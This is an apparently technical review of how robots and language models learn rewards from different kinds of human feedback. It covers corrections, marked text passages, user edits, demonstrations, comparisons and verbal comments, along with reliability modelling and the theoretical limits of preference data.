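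*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) presents a method that doesn't need a fixed list of features. It trains a neural network to give the person's corrected movement a higher reward than slightly altered versions generated by a program. The paper reports more accurate learning than with earlier methods, especially on tasks the designers hadn't anticipated. But the person never sees the altered versions, so much of the training data rests on the assumption that they are worse.

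### Marking a passage for the model to rewrite

For a language model, the closest equivalent of a push is an edit to its text, which takes a person much longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) divide this work between an annotator and the model that wrote the response. The annotator marks the passages they like or dislike and ticks reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy." The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, from the start of the response to the end. Each version forms a training pair with the version before it, and the newer one counts as preferred.

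The responses answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia articles and research papers. Annotators marked 277 responses, with an average of 4.7 disliked and 0.5 liked passages in each, and the rewriting produced 1,303 steps. Marking two responses and choosing the better one took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison, and gave the developers about 10 training pairs instead of 1.

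CH-Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. Four people then made 263 comparisons between the resulting models' answers to new questions. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, which chess players use and which follow the Bradley–Terry formula in different units:

| Training data | Pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
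| None | – | 1383 |
| Plain comparisons | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Rewriting steps, reduced in number | 277 | 1620 |
| All rewriting steps | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point lead over plain comparisons implies that people would prefer the model trained on all the steps about 73% of the time. With so few judgments, the true lead could plausibly be from 4 to 247 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 51% to 81%. When a language model judged instead of people, the lead was 253 points.

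The almost fivefold difference in the number of pairs seems to have mattered very little. With the steps cut to 277, the model lost only 14 points, which is well within the margin of error. The advantage probably comes from the kind of pair. Two independent responses differ in many ways, so the better one usually has some faults that the other avoids, whereas a successful rewrite improves on the original without introducing new faults.

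But the annotators supplied only part of that improvement. In one example, the model had written that a disappointed restaurant reviewer expected more toppings on some nachos. The rewritten passage adds that a poor ratio of toppings to chips can make the dish feel incomplete, and that the reviewer expects attention to detail. An annotator can ask for more depth by ticking a box, but the model decides what to add. No annotator checked the rewrites before training, and CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some steps may have made a response worse, for instance by leaving it half in one style and half in another.

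The experiment also never had the model rewrite its responses without marks, or with marks from another language model, so some of the 169 points might come from the rewriting alone. Since the model was small, the result doesn't show whether a much stronger model would gain as much from rewriting its own answers.

To check agreement, CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators judge the same 100 items. The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on the exact passages was close to zero. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that the annotators weren't contradicting each other, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault. This is plausible. If a response has 20 faults that everyone would recognise and each annotator marks five at random, two annotators will share only 1.25 marks on average. But the marks would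 overlap just as little if each annotator objected to things the others liked. Asking annotators to judge one another's marks would show which explanation is right.

### When extra effort pays for itself

Annotators ticked nearly four reasons for each of about ten marks. If the marking had been added to their usual work, the 36 extra seconds would have allowed less than a second per tick, which seems too fast. The marks more likely replaced some of the thinking that annotators would otherwise have done silently. CH-Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that writing down reasons added little to the work because their annotators already had to read a difficult question and two long responses before answering.

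People giving feedback therefore need time to understand the material, which takes about as long in every format, and time to respond. When understanding takes most of the time, a richer response adds little to the total. Here the marks only had to raise the information from each pair of responses by 9% to make up for the extra time. A single reason chosen from the list of 19 complaints can carry up to 4.2 bits, while the comparison carries at most 1.

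The same marks might not be worthwhile for short items. If a comparison takes five seconds and marking adds 36 seconds, the marked comparison has to provide more than eight times as much information to yield more per second than the comparison alone.

Corrections to a robot have the same advantage. Someone who supervises a robot arm is already watching it, so a push adds only a moment of effort, and its direction and size both carry information. A push also improves the task in progress, whereas comparing two video clips helps only later. But the person needs to know what the right movement feels like, and pushing can't teach a robot to do a backflip.

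### Learning from edits

When an editor changes the text directly, the model doesn't have to work out the revision itself. CH-Wang and colleagues mention research from 2025 in which experts edited responses themselves, and describe this as mentally demanding and hard to scale. Their experiment didn't include direct editing, so it doesn't show whether an expert's rewrite is worth the extra time.

Many users already edit a model's drafts for their own purposes, which gives the developer feedback at no cost. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use these edits. Developers can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited text as preferred to the draft, or train the model to reduce the number of words users change.

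The best way to train on a user's edit depends on how thorough the user is. Suppose a user wants five changes to a summary but makes only two. The edited text is better than the draft but still not what the user wants, so a model trained to imitate it learns to write half-corrected summaries. The unfinished edit does less harm if the model is trained on a comparison of the two versions, because the comparison only indicates which one is better.

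Misra and colleagues tested this on summaries and emails, with language models playing the users. Thorough users edited for every preference they had, and partial users for a random selection. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to change after training, as a fraction of the draft's length:

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
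|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked fairly well on summaries with thorough edits and hardly at all with partial ones. Combining the two methods was by far the best choice for summaries but not for emails. When the edits were thorough, training on preferences alone produced worse summaries than no training. Misra and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to produce repetitive text. They didn't test the third use in these experiments because it was hard to implement.

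Real users also know things the model doesn't. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits after which a clinician edited an AI-written note. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived later. The edit is correct, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to write down laboratory results it has never seen.

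The researchers couldn't publish the real notes, so they ran their training experiments on hospital summaries with simulated edits based on what clinicians had written. Training three small models on all the edits brought their summaries closer to the clinicians' versions but made them less faithful to the patients' records. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

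Jeong and colleagues then had another language model find the unsupported edits and undo them before training. This kept much of the improvement and mostly prevented the loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries for ten patients with the untrained model's. The summaries were less faithful to the records in eight cases after training on all the edits, but at least as faithful in nine after training on the filtered edits. The filter helped even though it agreed with clinicians on only about 78% of the edits checked for one of the models.

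### What a correction cannot show

Corrections stay close to the behaviour that prompted them. If a robot goes round a table on the left, a push can show that it should keep further from the edge, but not that the route on the right would have been much better. If a model answers a question when it should have asked for clarification, marking the wordy sentences only produces a more concise answer. CH-Wang and colleagues kept edits even closer to the original by telling the model to keep each one roughly as long as the original text unless the feedback clearly called for a change. A full demonstration outlines a task and a correction refines one part of it, so Mehta and Losey combine the two.

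The size of a correction is also a poor guide to how bad the original was. Deleting one zero from a drug dose changes a single word, while turning a paragraph into bullet points might change a hundred. If training weights corrections by the number of words changed, the formatting counts a hundred times as much as the overdose. Similarly, a person straightens a tilted cup with the same push whether it holds cold water or boiling coffee. With marked passages, too, a false statement and a wordy one each produce one training pair. A developer could use the reasons given for the marks to give false statements more weight, but someone would first have to decide how much more.

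Finally, people may leave a passage alone without approving of it. A busy doctor may correct the medication and ignore three clumsy sentences. In Misra and colleagues' scheme, an unedited draft counts as perfect, although the user may have given up on it and written the email from scratch. CH-Wang and colleagues let annotators mark what they liked, but nine out of ten marks were dislikes. To learn whether unmarked text is acceptable, a developer has to ask annotators about it directly, and they would then have to judge every passage instead of only the few that caught their attention.

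## The formats on the same tasks, alone and combined

The formats are hard to rank from separate experiments because each experiment had its own task, annotators and measure of success. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested six formats on the same ten simulated tasks. In six, a simulated body learns to run, hop, walk or swim; in one, a robot arm sweeps an object into place; and in three, a car drives through traffic. Each format supplied 10,000 feedback items per task.

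A program with access to the true reward gave all the feedback in place of people, with help from expert controllers already trained by reinforcement learning. It used clips of up to 50 steps, recorded at many stages of the experts' training, so the behavior in them ranged from clumsy to skilled.

| Format | How the program produced an answer |
|---|---|
| Score | Divided the range of total rewards into ten equal bands and gave the clip its band, from 1 to 10 |
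| Comparison | Chose the clip with the higher total reward, skipping near ties |
| Correction | Let an expert start from the same state and kept its clip if it beat the original |
| Demonstration | Presented the expert's clip as better than random behaviour |
| Description | Sorted similar moments into 10,000 clusters and gave each cluster's average reward |
| Descriptive comparison | Chose the cluster with the higher average reward |

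A description corresponds to a statement such as "situations like this one are worth 3 points". The reward models for scores and descriptions learned to predict the number, and the other four used the Bradley–Terry formula.

Descriptions and descriptive comparisons generally trained the best robots, although demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Across the tasks, at least one other format matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Robots trained with some formats did as well as the expert controllers on three tasks. On others, such as swimming and four-legged running, the robots did much worse than with the true reward. One possible reason is that the reward models did not change after the robots began practising. Christiano and colleagues had found that comparisons collected entirely in advance taught only part of a task.

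The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks. A score covers 50 steps, and the reward model has to infer which steps account for it, whereas a description attaches a reward directly to one kind of moment. Ten thousand descriptions are together a rough copy of the reward function. To write one, a person would have to look at a cluster of joint angles and speeds and state its average reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such answers would be difficult. Performance also fell more with descriptions and scores than with comparisons when the researchers cut the number of items, but that test is hard to interpret because the bands and clusters still came from the full dataset.

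### Noise, and a misleading measure of quality

Metz and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding random errors to the rewards used to generate the answers. These errors could move a score into another band, and they reversed comparisons mostly when the two clips had similar rewards. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded positions and actions instead. As the noise grew, reward models trained on scores and comparisons agreed much less with the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained robots' performance, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it kept the reward model from overfitting to pairs that were nearly identical.

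How closely a learned reward agreed with the true reward was a poor guide to how well the robot performed. The robots did badly on the four-legged task even though the learned rewards tracked the true reward closely. On the humanoid task, agreement was low, but the robots came close to the experts' performance, particularly with demonstrations.

Both results make sense given what training requires. A reward model that gives 1 to anything resembling expert walking and 0 to anything resembling random flailing is useless for grading mediocre gaits, so its agreement is low, but a robot that maximises it learns to walk. A model with high agreement can still train a robot badly, because the researchers measured agreement on recorded clips, and a robot in training soon does things that those clips don't contain. If the same holds for language models, the 1.5-point lead of scores over plain comparisons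 on RewardBench doesn't show which would train the better chatbot.

The simulation doesn't account for how easy people find comparisons, which is the main argument for using them. At three to five seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person 8 to 14 hours. Ten thousand demonstrations would require someone to steer every joint of a running body for up to 50 steps at a time, which hardly anyone could do even once. The simulated errors are also too uniform. Scores and comparisons both came from the same disturbed rewards, so the experiment couldn't reproduce Shah and colleagues' finding that comparisons were more accurate on Mechanical Turk.

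### Reliability differs between formats

A learner that combines formats has to decide how far to trust each one. The choice formula represents this trust with $\beta$, which measures how reliably a person picks better options. Many systems use one value throughout, but Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate $\beta$ separately for each format. They give a person a known reward function, such as points for squares of certain colours, and ask the person to answer as if that reward function described what they wanted. They then choose the value of $\beta$ that makes the answers most probable. In simulation, estimating $\beta$ from 20 such answers worked about as well as knowing its true value.

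For example, suppose a robot is choosing between two reward functions. One favours a detour around a laptop, which is what the person wants, and the other favours the short route over it. Each function gives its favoured route one more unit of reward than the other route. With $\beta = 2$, the person answers a comparison correctly 88% of the time. The joystick is so awkward that $\beta$ is only 0.2 for demonstrations, so 55% of them follow the detour.

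Each answer multiplies the odds of the reward function it supports by $e^{\beta}$, which is 7.4 for a comparison and 1.2 for a demonstration. Suppose the robot receives one comparison and then two demonstrations:

| Feedback and how the robot weighs it | Chance of choosing the right reward function |
|---|---|
| One comparison | 88% |
| One comparison and two demonstrations, with $\beta = 2$ for all | 74% |
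| One comparison and two demonstrations, each with its true $\beta$ | 88% |

If the robot weights all feedback equally, it follows the majority, so two clumsy demonstrations can override a reliable comparison and leave the robot worse off than with the comparison alone. When the robot instead weights each piece of feedback by its true reliability, the demonstrations only make it slightly more or less confident.

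Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does much more damage than underestimating it. If a person never errs, the true reward function fits the answers at least as well as any other at every value of $\beta$, so a low guess only reduces the robot's confidence. If the person does err, the probability of the mistaken answer under the true function shrinks exponentially as $\beta$ rises. They therefore advise guessing low when in doubt. In the laptop example, though, a robot that assumes $\beta = 0.2$ for both formats still takes a majority vote and is still wrong 26% of the time, although it is less confident.

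Even when people were equally reliable in both formats (the same $\beta$), comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when $\beta$ was low, and less informative when it was high. A demonstrator chooses among all possible paths, and a careless choice usually reveals little. A comparison can limit the choice to two paths that differ in a useful way.

Seven people tested the method in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Estimating $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating $\beta$ was especially helpful when the system chose between the two formats. The study is small, and its calibration step requires people to pretend convincingly that they want something. Because $\beta$ is a single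 number, it also can't describe every kind of error, and estimating it didn't help in simulations of people who overrate the chance of good outcomes.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

The most common combination starts with a demonstration and then adds comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) uses the demonstration as a weak first guess, setting its reliability to 0.02 and that of comparisons to 1. With simulated users, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. At five seconds per comparison, it saves time if it takes less than about one to two minutes, depending on the task.

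Three demonstrations worked better than one in the lunar landing task and, briefly, in the driving task. With the arm, where good demonstrations are harder to give, the robot learned more slowly with three than with one. This is a milder version of the laptop problem, since three demonstrations were still better than none.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred using the mixture and judged that it produced the more capable robot. In a new layout with the obstacle closer to the robot, many robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. But people didn't find the mixture significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, so people waited more than 11 minutes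 for all 15.

Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come before comparisons. A person would give the same demonstration at any point, but the robot can choose comparisons that address what the demonstration left uncertain. In simulation, the order made a consistent but small difference. The proof assumes that the robot will get both, so it doesn't contradict the finding that an unreliable demonstration may not be worth requesting.

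The older method of combining demonstrations with comparisons depends on a fixed list of features. Mehta and Losey tested it against their neural network on 500 simulated users, with one demonstration and ten comparisons each. The neural network learned better when the robot lacked one of the three relevant features, but the older method did at least as well when the robot had all three.

### Letting the system choose the format

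*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) chooses the format of each question based on what the robot has already learned, which a fixed order can't do. It finds the most informative demonstration request, correction, comparison and yes-or-no question, then asks whichever should yield the most information.

In three of four simulated tasks, the system asked for a demonstration first and then almost only for comparisons, the order people had already been using. In the fourth task, demonstrations weren't available, and it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. Over 20 questions, it learned more accurately on average than systems that used only one format or a system that always began with three demonstrations. The advantage was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation, where a second demonstration mostly repeats the first.

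Fitzgerald and colleagues also tested a version that takes cost into account. They set the costs themselves, at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes-or-no question, and the system then asked more yes-or-no questions. But it divides the information by the logarithm of the cost, which reduces the ratio between a demonstration and a yes-or-no question from 4 to 1.9. Multiplying every cost by ten would reduce it further, to 1.4, although the work would be the same. Dividing by the cost itself, as in the information rate, keeps the ratio at 4 in both cases.

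The simulated teacher never made a mistake, and the system assumed that all four feedback formats were equally reliable. With human teachers, the system could repeatedly ask for demonstrations that seem informative in theory but that nobody can give properly.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares formats by how many candidate reward functions they rule out. After five answers, demonstrations had ruled out the most, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, in which a person halts the robot. With unlimited answers, comparisons ruled out the most and demonstrations fell behind corrections. A demonstration shows at once that one path is at least as good as every other path from the same starting point. It doesn't rank those other paths against each other, which comparisons can eventually do.

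Where the robot asked for feedback mattered even more. The researchers generated 50 layouts of a grid world and 50 of a game with lava, and held back ten of each for testing. Their algorithm picks the layouts and questions that rule out as many reward functions as possible. It led to perfect behaviour with every format on the new grid world layouts, and to nearly perfect behaviour in the lava game. With the same number of randomly chosen questions, the robots did worse in every format. Emergency stops beat comparisons when the lava game questions were random, because a person stops the robot just before it reaches the lava, while two random paths rarely differ in whether they touch it.

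The algorithm simulates a teacher who knows the exact reward function and never errs. A person who knew the function that well could simply write it down. The results are best read as an upper limit on what good questions can achieve. Near that limit, the format made hardly any difference.

### Feedback in words

A comment such as "move farther from the stove" compares the movement a person has just watched with a better one that nobody needs to show. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, train robots on such comments. They start with pairs of movements and sentences that describe how movement B differs from movement A, without any preference for either. One network turns each movement into a vector, $\phi_A$ or $\phi_B$, and another turns the sentence into a vector $\psi$. Training minimises

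$$-\ln \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. "Faster" thereby becomes a direction in the space of movements. When a user later asks for a faster movement, the robot treats that direction as one in which the user's reward rises.

In studies with people, learning from comments was 11.3% more time-efficient than learning from comparisons, and users rated the results 23.9% higher. Ratings rose by another 8.3% when the system chose which movement to show instead of picking one at random. The time saving is much smaller than the near-doubling in speed that Bıyık reports for this kind of feedback. It is also smaller than one might expect when people watch one movement instead of two, perhaps because composing a sentence takes longer than pressing a button.

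The comments are more restricted than ordinary language. Each is supposed to improve one aspect of the movement, and the robot can only connect words to differences that resemble those in its training data. Training also keeps the length of every sentence's vector close to 1, so the length can't distinguish "slightly slower" from "much slower".

Words can also clarify why someone made a choice. Someone who picks one film over another may care about the humour, the cast or the running time. A language model might represent each film by 4,096 numbers, and 20 choices can't determine a weight for each number. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model list reasons for choosing each option and condense them into ten named qualities, such as emotional depth. They then find the direction in the 4,096 numbers that best matches each quality, which leaves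 only ten weights to learn.

In the test, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The system predicted further choices more accurately with the named qualities than with ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But random directions are easy to beat. The ten directions in which the options varied most did about as well as the named qualities for films and somewhat worse for dilemmas, so the gain for films didn't depend on naming qualities.

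Some participants could also correct the system. After each choice they saw three inferences in words, such as how much they seemed to like humour. One group could accept or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-level scale. The table shows the further change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Type of edit | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
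| Choose a level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The loss of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. Participants still preferred the edited profile of their tastes in all four cases, including the one where editing hadn't improved the predictions. People may like a system that takes their input whether or not it learns more, which is also a reason for caution about the user ratings in the robot study.

The edits helped most when people had made only a few choices, and the advantage faded as they made more. For dilemmas, the system also gave the edits too much weight while people were using it. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the gains in the table afterwards, with better settings that mostly gave the edits half their original weight or less. The median session lasted 14 minutes for dilemmas and 10 for films, including practice and evaluation, so these times don't show whether three edits took longer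 than another choice or two.

### Costs and results by format

The table below collects the main figures for each format. Figures are comparable only between rows with the same letter, which share a task and a measure:

- **A** is the word experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, with real response times and simulated answers.
- **B** is the study of marked passages by CH-Wang and colleagues.
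- **C** is *HelpSteer2-Preference*, in which the same annotators gave scores and comparisons.
- **D** is the study of prices by Whitfill and Slocum.
- **E** is the robot study by Hirota and colleagues.

Rows with a dash aren't comparable with any other row. The bits are upper limits, and real answers usually carry fewer.

| Format | Cost per answer | Most bits per answer | Best measured result | Main source of error | Group |
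|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 s (estimate) | 1 | 75% accuracy after about 5,700 s | Borderline words | A |
| Pick from four words and label | 6.5 s | 3 | 75% accuracy after about 3,060 s | Words of similar strength | A |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 s | 6.9 | 75% accuracy after about 3,310 s | Inattention | A |
| Compare two long texts | 419 s | 1 | Elo of 1465 | Texts that differ in many ways at once | B |
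| Compare and mark passages | 455 s | 1, plus up to 4.2 per reason | Elo of 1634 | Rewrites that nobody checks | B |
| Compare two responses | Not timed | 1 | 91.5 on RewardBench | No measure of strength | C |
| Score on five levels | Not timed | 2.3 | 93.0 on RewardBench | Different use of the scale | C |
| Compare two responses | Not timed | 1 | Preferred model in 83.3% of cases | Small and large differences count equally | D |
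| Compare and name a price | 6–10% above a comparison (annotators' estimate) | No fixed limit | Preferred model in 90.3% of cases | Hypothetical prices, limited wealth | D |
| Compare two robot movements | Baseline | 1 | Baseline | Movements that look alike | E |
| Comment on one movement | 11.3% better time-efficiency overall | No fixed limit | Ratings 23.9% higher | Words the robot can't connect to movements | E |
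| Goal photographs with yes-or-no checks | Not timed | log₂ of the number of states; 1 per check | 100% success on three real tasks, with 80 photographs and up to 75 checks | False successes | – |
| Compare two short clips | 3–5 s | 1 | 700 answers nearly matched the true reward on eight simulated tasks | Clips that look alike | – |
| Thumbs up or down | One click | 1 | Matched or beat training on pairs, with labels taken from existing comparisons | Who clicks, and why | – |
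| Push a robot arm | Not timed | log₂ of the number of possible pushes | Understanding rated 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 without learning | Unintended movement | – |
| Demonstrate the task | Not timed | log₂ of the number of possible paths | One replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, in simulation | Clumsy control | – |
| Describe a kind of situation | Not timed | No fixed limit | Generally the best of six simulated formats | Situations that people can't judge | – |

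## Preferences that restricted feedback cannot reveal

Suppose a person thinks that a dangerous error in a medical reply is 500 times as bad as a clumsy sentence. A reward function can represent that ratio, but the answer "A is better" doesn't reveal it. Another person wants a robot to choose any direction and keep to it. That person can show the preference by comparing video clips, but a reward function that scores each step separately can't represent it. Developers can therefore lose a preference when they collect feedback or when they fit a reward function to it, and a richer feedback format helps only with losses during collection.

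### Rewards that fit the same answers

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what even unlimited feedback in several formats cannot reveal about a person's reward function. They treat a format as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the answers a person with that reward would give. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no number of answers can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The reward is partially identifiable when the answers narrow it down to a set of reward functions but not a single one.

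This ambiguity is harmless if a developer only wants the best policy and every reward function in the group has the same best policy.

Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator leave the most about the reward function undetermined. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a clean route worth 10 or by a route over a rug worth 8. The demonstrator always takes the clean route, and would do the same if the rug route were worth 9.9 or −1,000. The demonstrations fit every reward function that makes the same actions best.

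A demonstrator who sometimes errs, but less often when the mistake costs more, also reveals how much worse the rug route is. Two kinds of change to the reward remain invisible even then. The first is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and give the hall a potential of 10 and every other state 0. The robot then gains 9 points for entering the hall and loses 10 for leaving it on the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it counts for only 9, and the two cancel. Crossing the hall is exactly as attractive as before.

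The second invisible change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability, and the floors are worth 10 and 0. Pressing the button is worth 5 on average. It would still be worth 5 if the floors were worth 1,000 and −990, so the demonstrator would press it just as often. But if an engineer then adjusts the lift so that it reaches the first floor 90% of the time, pressing the button is worth 9 under the true rewards and 801 under the alternative ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that when actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can assign the affected actions any average reward.

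Comparisons of short clips can reveal both changes if people judge clips by summed reward. A clip shows which floor the robot reached, and a clip that stops in the hall includes the gain of 9 without the later loss. If people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, the comparisons cannot reveal potential shaping, because it changes $V^*$ and $Q^*$ by the same amount. This is less of a concern because potential shaping never changes which policy is best.

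The strength of a preference is harder to recover. Error-free comparisons of single responses reveal only how a person ranks them, but comparisons of clips that contain several events can reveal more. Suppose a person prefers a clip in which a robot clears 20 plates and breaks a glass to one in which it does nothing, but would prefer the idle robot if the other cleared only 19. Breaking a glass is then between 19 and 20 times as bad as clearing a plate is good. Depending on the environment, such comparisons may determine everything about the reward except its unit, or reveal little more than how the person ranks individual steps.

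Annotators who make mistakes can reveal more than annotators who never do. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a known $\beta$ and every possible clip is available, their answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. This includes the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips cannot determine, because the proof assumes annotators can compare a one-step clip with an empty one. Real annotators rarely make that comparison. Skalse and colleagues also stress that the result depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes and on seeing each pair many times.

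Combining two formats removes some ambiguity if each can reveal something the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues find that most formats miss similar information as long as the environment stays the same, so changing the environment may help more. Demonstrations with the old lift show that the values of the two floors average 5. Demonstrations with the adjusted lift show that the average is 9 when the first floor is weighted 90% and the second 10%. Together, these results imply that the first floor has a value of 10 and the second has a value of 0.

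Almost all of these ambiguities are harmless when the goal is to find the best policy in an unchanged environment. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, because a ranking alone doesn't settle whether a risky action is worth taking. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that even unlimited error-free comparisons may leave the best policy unknown.

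### Three strategies and a compromise

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows that comparisons can't always identify the best model. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much worse the trained model can be than the best one. They assume that a language model already has a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that training only changes which strategy it uses for which query. The model can't tell all queries apart, so it must sometimes use one strategy for queries that need different ones. They also assume that the annotator can answer any number of questions and never makes a mistake.

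Suppose these three queries look the same to the model:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Borda points come from a voting rule that gives the best strategy on each query 2 points, the next 1 and the last 0. If annotators see every pair equally often, a single reward model fitted to their comparisons ranks the strategies in the same order as their Borda points. It therefore ranks A first, although C has the highest total utility. C loses narrowly to A on two queries and beats it by a wide margin on the third, but the comparisons record only which strategy won.

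A different way of counting wouldn't remove the ambiguity. If C scored 0.1 on every query, all the comparisons would be the same, and A would beat it 2 to 0.3. Choosing A is sensible here. If no score can exceed 1, C's total is at most 3, so the best total is at most 1.5 times A's.

The loss can be much larger with more strategies. Distortion is the best achievable utility divided by the utility achieved using ordinal feedback alone, in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any training algorithm, it is at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. They assume that there are far more queries than strategies or categories that the model can distinguish. The proof works roughly like this for 100 strategies:

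1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Queries in the first group rank strategy 1 first, queries in the second group rank strategy 2 first, and so on. They all rank the remaining strategies in the same order.
2. The algorithm sees these rankings and decides how often to use each strategy. At least one of the ten favourites, say strategy 7, gets no more than 10% of the use.
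3. Now choose utilities that fit the rankings but make this decision as bad as possible. For the seventh group, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. For the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01.
4. Always using strategy 7 gives an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm gets at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

The best model is therefore 5.7 times as good. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

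These utilities are chosen to defeat the algorithm, and real preferences may lead to a much smaller loss. Nobody knows how many strategies, in this sense, a real language model has. The loss also depends on which queries the model can tell apart. If it could distinguish query 3 from the first two, it could use A for those and B for query 3, and comparisons would be enough to reach the maximum total of 3.

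Zhao and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning is often a compromise like C, because checking one's work wastes time on easy problems but prevents errors on hard ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they found two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model annotator preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This shows that comparisons can penalise backtracking, but because both answers had to be correct, the test left out backtracking's main benefit. A competent annotator would choose the careful answer when only that one is right, so the overall effect depends on how often that happens.

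### Whether inconsistency reveals strength

Both the theorem and the example assume error-free answers. If people's mistakes follow a known pattern, their inconsistency may supply the missing information. Zhu and colleagues relied on such a pattern to prove that comparisons recover the true weights of a reward function. Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a general method. People compare a new trajectory with one fixed trajectory many times, and the method converts the fraction of wins into a reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. It skips these comparisons when all the reward functions that still fit the earlier answers give the new trajectory roughly the same reward.

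Noise in the annotators' answers can even make a reward model rank strategy C first. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, they choose C over A 47.5% of the time on each of the first two queries and 71% of the time on the third. Over all three queries, they choose C in 55% of its comparisons with A and 63% of those with B, so a reward model fitted to these answers ranks C first. This happens only if annotators are inconsistent enough. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 14, they choose C over A less than 20% of the time on the first two queries, and A ranks first again.

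Zhao and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on noise. The first is that mistakes may have little to do with how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum also argue this.

The second is that a learner has to know the formula that connects strength to mistakes. Wang and colleagues give an example in which people prefer the first of three outcomes to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the first to the third 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these figures with gaps of 0.85 and 1.39, and another formula fits them with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. The second gap is 1.64 times the first under Bradley–Terry and 1.5 times the first under the other formula. That difference can determine whether a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth taking.

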